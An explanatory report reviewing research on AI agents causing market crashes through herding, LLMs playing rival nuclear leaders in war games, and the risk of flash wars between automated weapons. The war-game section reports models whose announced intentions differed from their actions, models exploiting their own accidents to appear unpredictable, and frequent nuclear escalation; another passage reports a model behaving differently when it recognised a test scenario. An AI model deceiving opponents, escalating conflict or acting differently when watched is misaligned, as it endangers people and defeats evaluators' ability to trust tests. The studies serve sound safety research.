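In the middle range of θ, the agents gave different answers. At θ = 0.55, some agents assumed in their written reasoning that the others would choose the outcome best for everyone, and stayed. The rest assumed that the others would play safe or were equally likely to stay or redeem, or planned for the worst case, and redeemed. The requests were identical, and the researchers had set the model to minimize randomness, but tiny numerical differences between runs still led to different reasoning.

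This disagreement damped the response. If 10 agents redeem at θ = 0.6, the other 20 still earn 1.125 by staying, so they have no reason to follow. But it is hard to predict how many will redeem.

The researchers also gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. The Q-learning agents redeemed more than theory predicts, but no longer all did so at once. The language-model agents reasoned more alike than before, each assuming that the others would redeem below some common cutoff. They redeemed around the level theory predicts, about 0.57. The way the agents received information therefore mattered as much as the type of AI.

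This experiment tested only one language model, and each agent decided once without seeing anyone else leave, so it could not produce a chain of withdrawals. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations without these limits, in which the agents' decisions repeatedly change a shared financial state. The simulations showed substantial fragility across model families, although nobody instructed the agents to destabilize anything.

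### When many investors use the same model

Investors increasingly take advice from the same few AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage portfolios for many clients. The agents follow rules and are not language models, but Kohli made their forecasts as similar as earlier studies had found real models' outputs to be.

One way to express that similarity is the number of independent investors whose combined demand would fluctuate as much as that of all the clients together. For a large number of clients it is

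n = 1/[(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

H is the sum of the squared market shares of the AI providers, ρ is the part of a model's forecasts that all providers have in common, and h is the part specific to each client. In September 2026 one chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide use, which makes H about 0.66. With ρ = 0.48 and h = 0.4, n is 2.0, so any number of clients would behave like two independent investors. Ten equal providers would only raise n to about 3.1, and more competition could not raise it above 3.5, because the providers' models resemble each other. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) argues that two funds with entirely different models can still make the same trade, because both use similar prices and company filings.

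In Kohli's simulation, market-wide selling came from the automatic risk rules attached to each portfolio rather than from such uniformity. A shared forecast mostly favours some shares over others, so the agents crowd into and out of the same companies while their total holdings barely change. Under the risk rules, half the agents reduced their holdings when volatility rose above a target, and 30% halved them after a loss of 15%. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading lowered the whole index by at least 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market, and by at least 2.2% when they managed 15%. An otherwise similar adviser that checked portfolios once a month, on different days for different clients, caused falls about half to two-thirds as large.

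The remedies that worked acted on these rules. The table shows how each changed the market-wide fall caused by the agents.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | about 0% |
| Large random variations in each agent's forecasts | +12% |
| Spreading each sale over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' total trading on busy days | −35% |
| Giving the agents different rule settings | −52% |
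| The last three together | −63% |

Giving the agents different settings was the best remedy with volatility targets, because the agents all measured the same rise in volatility. Slower selling helped most with loss limits, because each large sale otherwise caused further losses.

Very little of this selling was a cascade in the strict sense. Kohli estimated a gain of 0.06 even in a version with stronger price effects and risk rules for every agent, which means the agents' reactions to their own price effects added about 6%. The agents sold together mainly because they saw the same turbulence, a common shock. However, the simulation advances one day at a time, so it could not show a chain of sales that finished within an hour.

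Sharing a model is more dangerous when the model is wrong. Kohli made one provider's forecasts falsely pessimistic for five days. The index fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten providers with equal shares. When every provider made the same mistake, the number of providers made no difference.

When Kohli replayed the prices of 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the three remedies. The fall of 2008 was no deeper, because the agents sold early and bought back before the low. These results come from one author's simulation of 20 large American companies, and Kohli notes that large-scale data on real trading by such agents do not yet exist. The finding about providers also depends on the assumption that forecasts mostly rank one share against another. A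 widely used model that advised its clients to leave the stock market would more closely resemble the case of the faulty provider.

### Four hundred agents in a falling market

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models react to prices and news, then built a market of agents with those reactions. They showed each model 108 market snapshots, repeating each snapshot three times. Every snapshot included recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and half also included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation.

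All three models usually sold the entire holding when they saw the report. Without it, they differed. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold 89% of the time when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the holding was losing money.

In the simulated market, a share is worth $100, ordinary traders buy below that price and sell above it, and each agent decides every four minutes. When an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, the price fell by 9.2%, about as much as in the crash of 2010. The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents.

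| Agents' decisions | Outside seller | Fake report only |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.3% | 9.6% |

The fake-report column shows a common shock. The report reached nearly all the agents directly, so each would have sold even if the others had done nothing, and the three models did almost equal damage. The other column shows a cascade, because the agents could react only to falling prices, which their own sales then lowered further. By the total-response formula, the gain was about 0.47 for the DeepSeek agents, about 0.15 for the Gemini agents and zero for the Luna agents.

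A simple fixed rule did far more harm than any of the models. Wang and Saxena added a stop-loss that sold an agent's holding once its loss reached 3%, and the price then lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The density rule explains this, because hundreds of agents with the same setting had thresholds close together. When a 3% loss instead stopped the agent from trading, the price fall caused by the outside seller returned to 9.2%, so the action taken at the threshold mattered more than whether the responder could reason.

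The agents' instructions also affected the results. When the researchers divided the agents among five types of investor, one of which followed price trends, even Luna agents deepened the fall caused by the outside seller to 12.7%.

Timing also had a large effect. DeepSeek agents that decided every minute deepened the fall to 35.9%, because they sold again before ordinary buyers could absorb the earlier sales. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, the fall was 13.3%. With a mixture of the three models, it was 12.8%. Variety among models helped here, unlike in Kohli's simulation, because a third of the agents used Luna and did not react to prices.

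With DeepSeek agents, the pause that American exchanges apply to single shares reduced the price fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. The pause never started in 300 runs with the fake report, because the agents' sales were spread over about four minutes, which gave the price band time to fall with the price. Freezing the agents' own orders after a sharp fall, without waiting for the language model, worked in both cases.

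These figures describe a thinly traded share, whose price falls by 2.6% when about $12 million of it is sold over ten minutes. For a share with five times as many buyers, it took about 1,500 agents for the fake report to cause a crash every time. Wang and Saxena's agents also mostly followed a table of the models' earlier answers. In a live test, the researchers asked Luna for every decision in the ten minutes after the fake report, using prices that the agents' own sales had moved. The market crashed about as often as before, which suggests the table was a fair substitute for that model.

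### How far AI agents have entered markets

Regulators have warned about such agents, but there is little evidence of how much they trade. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England said in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the SEC chair, some about herding by AI agents at registered brokers.

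Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. The 1,500 agents in the deeper simulated market would equal about 1% of these accounts, although the comparison assumes that those agents all hold the same share and rely on the same model. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors that Kohli cites, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. Many of these investors presumably still place their own orders. Neither figure measures the volume of trading that AI agents control.

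Existing rules require American brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and firms in the European Union that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for AI traders and found none that described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. Comparing research prototypes with these rules is a little unfair, since a real broker would add its own checks. But a limit on each account would not stop hundreds of customers from each selling 300 shares at the same time.

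Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how developers trained those systems. Their experiments support this, because a regulator who knew only how many agents held shares in a fund could not predict whether the agents would leave the fund at the same time.

### Nuclear crises with two AI leaders

In markets, other traders can buy what the agents sell, but a crisis between two states may have nobody in that role. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

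In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne ranked them on a numerical scale for analysis, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

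The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. Each model's game against itself counts as two of these appearances.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic attack or went further | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

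In 95% of the games, both sides at least made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels. Payne counts these signals separately from the use of a weapon, so Singer's figure of 95% for models that turned to nuclear weapons does not show how often each model used them.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Threats did little to restrain opponents, who usually escalated in response. Opponents moved to a lower level only 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level, and 18% of the time after the use of a tactical weapon or anything stronger.

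Models were no safer when they played against copies of themselves. Two Claude leaders reached nuclear use on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two GPT-5.2 leaders crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 6 but continued to the 40-turn limit. The Claude leaders assessed each other's statements as highly credible, which theorists usually consider stabilizing, but Payne attributes their rapid escalation to the confidence this gave them. This explanation is only a hypothesis because each model played itself only once.

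### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or a disobeyed order. The simulation told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the action. Contrite tit for tat, a strategy from game theory, fails under the same condition.

At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, but the risk on any one move could still have been small. An average game had about 16 turns and 32 choices, so if every choice carried the same risk, roughly 6% per choice would be enough to produce that figure.

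The opponents had no way to recognize an accident, so they probably responded to accidental nuclear moves much as they did to deliberate ones, backing down about a quarter of the time. Each model's record of its opponent's behaviour faded over time, except for occasions when the opponent had gone far beyond its announced intention. A large accident would look the same as one of these occasions, so the record of it would not fade.

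Models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "madman" window, because the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its territorial gains. In a real crisis, a leader might instead call the other side to explain, as officials could have done after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The models could announce intentions, but an opponent had little reason to trust an explanation from a player whose announcements often differed from its actions, as Gemini's did half the time.

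Accidents also caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and, in the other, a series of tactical strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The simulation raised both actions to the maximum. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. An accident is thus most dangerous when the intended action is already close to the top of the scale, because even a small increase can then reach the maximum.

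### The effect of a deadline

Twelve of the 21 games had a fixed final turn. GPT-5.2's play changed more than the other models' did in these games. Without a deadline, it usually showed restraint, used nuclear weapons in only one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won 75% of its games against the other models. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning two of six games, compared with six of six without one.

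Players' incentives change when they know which turn is the last, because nobody can punish a move made on that turn and a losing player has no later chance to recover. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched tactical strikes on the nineteenth, which an accident escalated into strategic war. Gemini had just predicted that its opponent would stop short of nuclear weapons, citing GPT-5.2's record of threats without action.

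Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario's other details. Some deadline scenarios also described a threat to the regime's survival, which could justify extreme measures with or without a time limit. Still, GPT-5.2's large change is a good reason to test models both with and without deadlines. Tests in open-ended crises alone would have made it look unusually cautious, and launch-on-warning policies impose such deadlines in real crises.

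### Earlier and later tests

Payne's games continue work published in 2024 by Rivera and colleagues, who had older language models run invented countries in war games. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Each model answered every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses in total. The eight models included GPT-5.2, which was also in Payne's games, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which are later versions of the other two models in those games.

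Nuclear weapons featured much less in these answers. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their responses to the escalation scenarios, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

Part of the difference arises because Payne counted whole games, while the benchmark counted single answers. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time and made 16 independent choices, it would use nuclear weapons in about 26% of games. Payne's lowest figure is 64%, so other factors must explain the rest. Payne's models played leaders with described personalities and faced an opponent that escalated in return. The benchmark asked for a single recommendation and showed no consequences. Interaction between the models may have caused much of the escalation, but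 this comparison can't establish that because the scenarios and available actions also differed.

### From simulated play to deployed systems

The benchmark also shows that results from any small set of games might not repeat. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation prompts, although the researchers changed the order of the options each time. Payne played each pairing of models only once in a given scenario, so a second tournament might have had different winners, and the wars might have unfolded differently. The general tendency to escalate is better supported than any result about one pairing because it rests on hundreds of turns.

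Details that should not matter much can also change the answers. Seven of the eight models in the benchmark chose nuclear options most often when the question made North Korea the decision-maker. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the question included added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

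A model may also recognize a test. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false report of explosions at the White House that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the report named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. It sold in 96% of cases when the researchers replaced his name with "the President". A simulated crisis that resembles a famous one could also produce an answer that the model would not give in a new crisis.

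Simulations are better evidence of how failures can happen than of how often they would. Wang and Saxena's simulated market shows that sales by language-model agents can trigger more sales, but the strength of this effect depends on the number of agents, their instructions and the depth of the market, none of which is known for real trading. The nuclear games are further from likely use, because most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A model is more likely to assess a crisis or draft options for officials, which is closer to what the benchmark tested. Officials who consult a model only once would not learn how much its advice varies. Asking again with the options in a different order would often reveal this and would take a few seconds.

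## Whether automated weapons could produce a flash war

Some weapons already fire without a person approving each shot. If two hostile forces relied on such weapons, one mistaken shot might set off an exchange of fire before anyone understood what had happened. Writers on military AI call this a flash war, by analogy with flash crashes in markets. No flash war has occurred, so the evidence comes from existing weapons, war games and experiments with people who use military AI.

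### The argument and its premises

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, made the argument in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He pointed out that exchanges can stop trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, while battlefields have no such safeguard. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* develops the comparison at greater length. The argument has four premises:

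1. Opposing automated systems react to each other's acts.
2. Their replies amplify, so each act sets off more than it answers.
3. The exchange runs faster than people can intervene.
4. No authority over both sides can halt it.

If the systems do not react to each other, a mistaken shot triggers no further fire. If they do react but each reply is smaller than the last, the exchange dies out. If the exchange is slow, leaders can stop it, though they may choose not to.

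The comparison with markets is loose. In the 2010 flash crash, buyers returned within minutes and exchanges cancelled the worst trades. A battle has no equivalent of those buyers, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. But markets are more dangerous in one respect, because thousands of traders watch the same price, whereas a weapon reacts only to what its own sensors or network detect.

### Weapons that react to other machines

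The clearest existing examples of automated weapons are defensive. American warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, explains that waiting for a crew member's approval could mean losing the ship. Some armoured vehicles also intercept anti-tank rockets automatically.

These systems react to an opponent's machines, but they destroy the missile, not the launcher. Interception gives the opponent's weapons nothing new to respond to, so the chain ends after one round. A loop requires both sides to have weapons that respond by attacking.

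The table draws on Leys and on an analysis by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute. The analysis sorts military systems partly by how fast they make decisions.

| System | What it reacts to | Effect on the opponent | Time for human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, vehicle protection, missile defence | Incoming missile or rocket | Destroys the missile or rocket | Often none |
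| CAPTOR, a torpedo that waits underwater | Sonar signature of an enemy ship | Attacks the ship | Only before deployment |
| Loitering weapons and drone swarms | Targets found while searching | Attacks the target | Usually enough |
| Battlefield decision support | Data from many sensors | None until somebody acts on the advice | Usually enough |
| Automatic cyber response | Intrusion into a network | Blocks the intruder or strikes back | None |

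Most physical weapons that must react at machine speed are defensive, and most offensive weapons leave time for human approval. Today's weapons therefore only partly satisfy the premise that opposing systems react to each other. Planned forces come closer to satisfying it. According to Breaking Defense, the United States and China intend to deploy large fleets of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft in the Pacific. These machines would operate far from civilians, so much of what they encounter could be the other side's machines.

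Suppose one side's drones fire on any radar that locks onto them. The other side's radars lock onto any drone within 20 kilometres, and its ships fire on any drone that attacks. Each rule protects the side that uses it, but together they start a fight whenever a drone patrol strays within that range.

Encounters between automated weapons are harder to predict when the systems learn. Leys points to AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go player in 2017 and then, in games against itself, played in ways that experts found utterly strange. Commanders might similarly fail to foresee when their own weapons would shoot first. Experience may not help much, because both sides keep replacing their systems. Leys also argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy to beat. This is a good reason to let a weapon learn how to manoeuvre, but a military could still fix the conditions under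 which the weapon may open fire.

### What would make the replies grow

One shot can draw more than one in return because many weapons detect it. Suppose 20 enemy drones detect each shot and each has a 4% chance of firing back. The gain, or average number of return shots per shot, is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so an exchange ends after five shots on average. If both fleets grow by half, 30 drones detect each shot and the gain rises to 1.2. The exchange can then keep growing, even though the firing rules have not changed. Linking the drones' sensors also raises the gain, because more drones then learn of each shot. A control system could keep the gain at or below 1 by assigning at most one weapon to answer each shot.

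The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law gives a different reason for growth. A system built to maximize the chance of winning a battle may find escalation the best immediate move, as defection is in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. This depends on what the designers tell the system to maximize, and on which actions they allow it. It is also unclear how far the objective explains escalation by AI models in simulations. League and Dawson ran a crisis game with AI players as two nuclear-armed rivals, and the title of their article is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out.* (2026)

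*Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review by the American research organisation CNA, finds that states may be more willing to escalate when doing so puts none of their own people at risk. But a state that loses only a drone has less reason to hit back hard. Uncrewed forces could therefore bring more initial incidents but a lower gain (smaller replies relative to the provocation), at least until someone is killed.

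### Distance, ammunition and permission

Distance slows an exchange between fleets much more than one between neighbouring drones. At six times the speed of sound, a missile needs about eight minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres, and an ordinary cruise missile needs more than an hour. Drones two kilometres apart could exchange fire within seconds. However, an automated system can respond to a launch before the missile lands. Two fleets could each commit most of their missiles in the first minute, and the several minutes before impact would come too late for leaders to prevent those launches.

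Ammunition sets a firmer limit because a missile can be used only once, whereas fast traders in the 2010 flash crash could pass the same contracts back and forth indefinitely. With a gain of 1.2 and one initial shot, two drone fleets with 200 shots between them would run out in the 21st round, after about 40 seconds at two seconds a round. People would then have to decide whether to send more.

Permission rules are a weaker limit because militaries can change them. American policy calls for human judgement over the use of force, but it also covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once someone activates them. A crew that keeps a weapon under manual control in peacetime may switch it to automatic when an attack seems likely, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

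A flash skirmish between uncrewed forces is much easier to imagine than a flash war. To become a war, the skirmish would have to draw in more distant forces, which takes longer and today usually requires a person's order. The danger is that leaders would give this order believing that the other side had attacked deliberately.

### Automated cyber retaliation

Computer networks remove most physical delays. An attack can cross the world in under a second, and the same program can run many times, at least until the target fixes the weakness it exploits. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers it unavoidable that defenders will let machines react, because humans would take too long to decide.

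That argument applies to blocking an intruder, which damps the exchange as shooting down a missile does, but not to striking back, which can usually wait until someone has examined the evidence. An automatic counterattack also needs a way into the opponent's network, which people have to prepare in advance unless the system can quickly find one itself. In 2018 Leys described even defensive autonomous cyberweapons as hypothetical, classified or both, so outsiders cannot tell how common automatic retaliation is.

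The greater problem is uncertainty about who attacked. Suppose an intruder routes an attack on state A through computers in state B. A's system traces the attack to B and strikes B. B's system then detects an unprovoked attack and strikes A. Both systems have followed their rules, but the intruder has started a conflict between two states that had no dispute.

Blaming the wrong state for an attack spreads an exchange to new states, but it does not necessarily increase the total force used. If every state answers an attack with 0.8 times its force and strikes only the most likely suspect, the total still shrinks each round, even when the suspect is innocent. If states instead strike every plausible suspect at that strength, the total grows, because with two suspects each unit of attack produces 1.6 units of reply.

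Such an exchange could disable a great deal without killing anyone directly, and leaders might still keep it from becoming a war. The exchange would be harder to contain if it reached military command networks. A state that suddenly loses contact with its forces may think an invasion has begun, and its remaining automated systems would be using old data.

### RAND's war game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) examined these problems through a war game. In the game, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance China, the dominant power in East Asia, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

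The Sasakawa Peace Foundation summarizes the moves:

1. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision system. The effect was small because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held a naval exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences on full automatic. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
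4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
7. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

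The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next. The researchers had speculated before the game that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. That was roughly true until the submarine sank, but Wong says "it was a different game after that".

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, meaning that a side acted on purpose but did not expect its act to escalate the conflict. Misjudgements about what an act means, which could occur at any speed, explain the sequence of moves at least as well. China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship carried little risk, and the Americans did not understand the one-ship blockade. No step in the foundation's summary clearly shows two machines trading fire too fast for people to stop them.

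The foundation also reports RAND's view that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. RAND considers the reverse arrangement, which China used, the most dangerous because machine decisions are harder to foresee and the losses are human. This is plausible, but a single game cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from the effects of China's aims or its players. The American and Japanese side, which was more cautious, also lost the initiative and finally retreated.

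One game can show that a sequence is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen. A single game could escalate to a missile attack even if only one in 20 such games would. Neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces on a large scale, so the machines' behaviour in the game was based on assumptions. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended further games.

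### The case against a flash war

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper by the American think tank CSIS, reports a more controlled test that CSIS ran in 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, acted for Green State in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over one of Green's allies. They did not know that the designers had scripted Purple's moves to escalate in each of three rounds. The designers randomly divided the players into two groups, and the only difference was that one group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities.

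The groups behaved alike in most respects. In each group, over 60% of players combined different types of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves, in the first round. The groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of these choices or, later, in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. CSIS concludes that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of AI. People also chose every Green move. With two groups of about 15, the comparison would usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. The experiment offers some evidence about how experienced people treat an uncertain opponent, but it cannot test whether opposing machines would escalate.

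It did find one significant difference. After Purple's large conventional attack in the third round, players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose stronger conventional strikes, hoping that a decisive blow would end the fighting and make up for what they did not know. Uncertainty about an opponent's AI capabilities may therefore lead people to respond with more force.

CSIS also argues that an AI system trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. Such a system would be slow to raise an alarm if its training data reflected how rare wars are. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that an algorithm for detecting nuclear attacks would have to train on simulated ones. Its designers would then in effect choose how common attacks are in the training data.

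Horowitz makes the stronger case for scepticism, arguing that states have good reasons to keep control. Leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. Militaries test their systems strictly and want them to work, which includes not risking an unwanted war. They may even trust new technology too little. In a survey from almost a decade ago, soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

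These reasons are very persuasive for nuclear weapons, Horowitz's main subject, but weaker for a ship's defences, because a navy that insists on approving every shot may lose the ship. They also apply to each state's own weapons, which might pass every test and still escalate when they meet an opponent's. Horowitz accepts that faster conventional fighting could push some states towards riskier nuclear arrangements.

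### Pressure for speed and trust in AI advice

Militaries are already using AI to make decisions faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces find and identify targets. Twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting team that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, it reportedly took minutes to give commanders information that once took hours or days.

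People still approve the targets, but their approval is a weak safeguard if they accept whatever the system recommends, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 2003, crews who trusted the Patriot missile system's mistaken identifications shot down friendly aircraft. Rejecting a correct identification can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of it.

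In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, whom two of the researchers had surveyed in 2022. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as its wing shape. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

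In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. Contrary to a common fear, the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. But they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, so exaggerated claims about a system could still mislead them.

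This is evidence that training helps, but it comes from cadets in an online exercise, not from officers under fire. The participants also had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who approves a rapid stream of recommendations may never form an independent view. Even an officer who takes ten seconds to consider a recommendation carefully would miss five rounds of an exchange that runs at two seconds a round. With a gain of 1.2, a round of fire would by then be about 2.5 times as large as when the officer started.

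### Brakes on escalation

The brakes differ mainly in whether one side can apply them alone.

| Brake | If only one side adopts it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for replying | Ends exchanges that stay below the threshold | Small attacks go unpunished |
| Weaker replies | Ends the exchange if they offset the other side's amplification | Weaker deterrence |
| Delay before replying | Slows every round | The attacker may destroy weapons that are waiting |
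| Human approval | Slows every round and may catch errors | Needs time and independent information |
| Hotline | Useless unless the other side answers and believes the message | A deceptive message could buy time for an attack |
| Agreed pause | Does not stop the other side | Difficult to verify |

One state can slow every round of an exchange by delaying its own weapons' responses, because the opponent's weapons have nothing to respond to until then. If A's weapons wait a minute and B's respond in a second, a full round takes just over a minute. The delay does not slow an opponent who is attacking deliberately and would continue whatever A did.

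The most practical step a state can take alone is probably to leave interception automatic and require human approval for any strike on ships, aircraft, territory or foreign networks. Interceptors have to act quickly and give the opponent little to respond to, while strikes can usually wait. The state would still run some risk of losing weapons before it approved their use. An opponent might also exploit the state's patience, as China did in RAND's game.

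A battlefield version of the trading halt would need both sides to take part. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes an "escalation metric" based on measures such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to pause or reduce attacks when the metric rose too fast, while surveillance continued. The Center acknowledges that combat has no central authority like a stock exchange, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause.

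Experience with trading halts suggests that a side expecting a pause would have a reason to attack before it begins, just as investors may sell before a halt. Verification would also be difficult. The proposal cites as a precedent the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors can test for a chemical, but a military could change its software as soon as they left.

More modest agreements may be easier to reach. Horowitz suggests one modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies shared information to prevent misunderstandings. States would tell each other about autonomous systems they deploy, so that an accident would look less like an attack. The agreement would work best in peacetime, and states may refuse to disclose details that reveal a weakness or help a rival improve its own systems.

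Some of this could begin without a treaty. Breaking Defense reports that a study based on a war game by Scharre's think tank and the Hoover Institution urged Washington to lead in writing rules for encounters between American and Chinese drones. If American drones always kept a set distance from other vessels, for example, Chinese crews could recognize a drone that came closer as a possible malfunction, even if China had not accepted the rule.
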